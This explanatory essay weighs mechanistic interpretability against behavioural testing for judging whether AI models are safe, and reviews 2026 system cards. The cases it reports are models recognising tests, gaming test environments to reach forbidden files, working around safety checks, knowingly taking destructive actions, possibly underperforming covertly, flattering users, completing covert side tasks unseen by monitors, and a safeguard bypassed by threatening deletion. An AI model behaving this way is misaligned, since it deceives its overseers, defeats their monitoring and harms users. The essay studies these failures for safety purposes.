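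A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the whole approach was a mistake. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. Any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out exceptions, which is where accidents tend to happen. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should study larger patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule.

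They also think the field's record is poor. One group found sentences that strongly activated a certain neuron in the language model BERT and saw a compelling pattern in them, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

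The argument from size is persuasive against explaining everything a model does, but much weaker against answering one question about it. Whether a model is treating a conversation as a test, for example, is a yes-or-no question, however many terabytes the network takes up. Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept looking inside models, and they favour methods that read and alter patterns of activity across many neurons. The subtraction that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 is one such method.

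In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer critics by arguing that mechanistic research need not start from the smallest parts. Biologists describe mechanisms in molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these levels is the only real one. Which level to study depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. Williams and colleagues also argue that behavioural and mechanistic evidence are not rivals, because finding out what a part of a network does requires seeing how it affects the output. With "mechanistic" defined this broadly, Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with them mainly about which methods will be useful.

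Whether interpretability makes models safer is an empirical question, and the evidence in 2025 was unfavourable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had begun to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit, and no analysis of the network's internals gave a warning or helped with the repair. Potts, an interpretability researcher, could not point to a real success in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on teams that try to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for the day when such tests stop working.

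A behavioural test can reveal a fault without revealing its cause or which part of the model to repair. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a tester who gets past a model's safeguard and obtains bomb-making instructions by threatening the model with deletion. Developers can sometimes fix a fault without knowing its cause or location, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but that success doesn't show that the fix will hold under a different kind of pressure.

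### One imperfect check among several

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but by May 2025 had come to think that no available method could realistically lead to them. Someone who finds no sign of deception inside a model may have missed it. Researchers who demand near-certainty from behavioural tests should hold internal tests to the same standard, which neither can meet. Nanda advised combining several imperfect checks.

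If a behavioural test and an internal one each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent, the two together miss only 4%. In the test of Qwen, however, both checks missed the planted phrase for the same reason, so using both was no better than using one. An internal check is most valuable when it fails in different circumstances from the behavioural test.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It had spent much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders, at first judging them by how well they reconstructed a model's activations, but Nanda felt that this had taught the team little. The team learnt more by using them for specific tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but linear probes worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. A linear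 probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

The team now picks a long-term goal, such as stopping models from believing they are being tested, and looks for a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. A researcher may follow their curiosity for about two weeks before checking whether the work helps with any such task. This is a sensible guard against self-deception, but it favours questions that already have a measurable answer. There may not yet be a way to measure whether a future model has an aim that nobody has thought to test for.

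Two papers from May 2026 turned such complaints into general standards. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say that a claim about how a network works should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict what the model will do on new inputs. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. It might respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would be harmless. No sentence in the training data can show which, because the two always occur together there, but a new sentence about a female doctor can.

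The same doubt applies to internal measures of test recognition. The activations that distinguish "this is a test" from "this is a real user" might instead track how artificial a prompt looks, in which case a strange but genuine request would also trigger them. Lee and colleagues mention a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat conversations but that didn't carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

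Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want interpretability researchers to judge their work by the decisions it makes possible. A method for controlling a model should beat obvious alternatives such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little further, and in one benchmark those alternatives often did better. They don't hold every exploratory study to this standard, but it is fair for anything a company uses as evidence of safety, because a weak method with an impressive name may be worse than none if it leads people to stop looking for problems.

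### Checking outputs and forecasting behaviour

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose treating an opaque model as a behavioural box. Experts would verify its outputs and certify its performance instead of trying to explain it to users. Patients rely on prescriptions without understanding pharmacology because they trust the doctors and pharmacists who do, and people could rely on AI in the same way. This is a form of computational reliabilism in which an institution certifies that the model is reliable. They still see a place for research on a model's internals, as a scientific project separate from certification.

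The proposal is attractive for a single diagnosis or a legal document, because an expert can check the result. But if a model can detect that it is being tested, as a drug cannot, certifying its performance under controlled conditions gives users less information than certifying a drug does. Experts also can't check every step an agent takes over several hours. For agents, Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs and software that enforces rules while the agent runs. These would help whether or not the model recognises tests, but only against actions that somebody has thought to forbid or knows how to spot in a log.

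It may even be possible to predict a language model's behaviour without understanding either the model or the predictions. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They ran a model ten times on each question to see how often it repeated its answer, and ran it again with parts of the question removed to see which parts mattered. They then trained a copy of the model to predict both results from a single run.

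These forecasters were more accurate than two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same reasoning as ordinary text. They also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They did worse when the researchers removed the reasoning or started from random weights. So the reasoning seems to contain information about the model's future behaviour that a normal reader doesn't get from it, and the forecasters can use that information without anyone being able to say what it is.

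This result fits Anderson's view, but it has the familiar limits of a pattern mined from data. The main forecaster predicted the behaviour of a model with only 7 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and factual claims, and it needed up to 600 further training steps to adapt to a new set of questions. It learnt from what the model did when researchers queried it. If the model behaves differently in real use, the forecaster will have learnt the wrong behaviour, and researchers won't be able to tell from its accuracy in the laboratory.

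### What companies relied on in 2026

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it has run. The 2026 cards contain the evidence companies used to defend their release decisions, but not everything that went into those decisions.

In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, based on an automated behavioural audit in which other AI systems put the model through many scenarios and score its conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the behavioural audit. It also reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught rare cases of it working around safety checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. An outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment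 to read files it should not have reached.

The same card puts its analyses of the network's internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". The heading fits because the claim that the model is reasonably safe rests on its behaviour, and the internal analyses help readers decide how much to trust the behavioural results.

With this release, Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

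Internal evidence did help explain why Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user had asked for, which behavioural tests could hardly have done. From outside, a model that deletes files because it has misunderstood its permissions looks the same as one that knows it is breaking a rule. Anthropic reports in its June card that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its actions were transgressive while it took them. This affects the remedy, because clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do little for a model that already knows the rule. However, the finding depends on the researchers having labelled the internal features correctly, which is the same problem as with the neuron for doctors.

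OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September on weaker assurances. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found signs that the model recognised tests in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the publication Transformer. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

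Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That absence should be weighed together with the failures that remained, the evidence that the model recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. This is an unusually frank description of what a behavioural record can't show. However, the revision came with no evidence from inside the model strong enough to fill that gap, and Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Forkast reports that monitoring the model's actions alone worked better than it had for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had a partial substitute, though this method also observes the model only from outside.

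On this evidence, interpretability was useful in 2026 but played a much smaller part than Amodei had hoped it would by 2027. It was reasonable to give more weight to behaviour than to internal measures, because researchers had seldom shown that those measures predict anything that matters. But a behavioural test deserves less weight if the model recognises it as a test. To find out how much less, the companies could run the behavioural audit on the ordinary model and again with its recognition of tests suppressed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. They could then publish both rates of misbehaviour, along with the rate after a random change to the model of the same size as the suppression.

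Monitoring real use avoids part of this difficulty, since there is no test for the model to recognise. It still depends on the monitor noticing what the model does. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.
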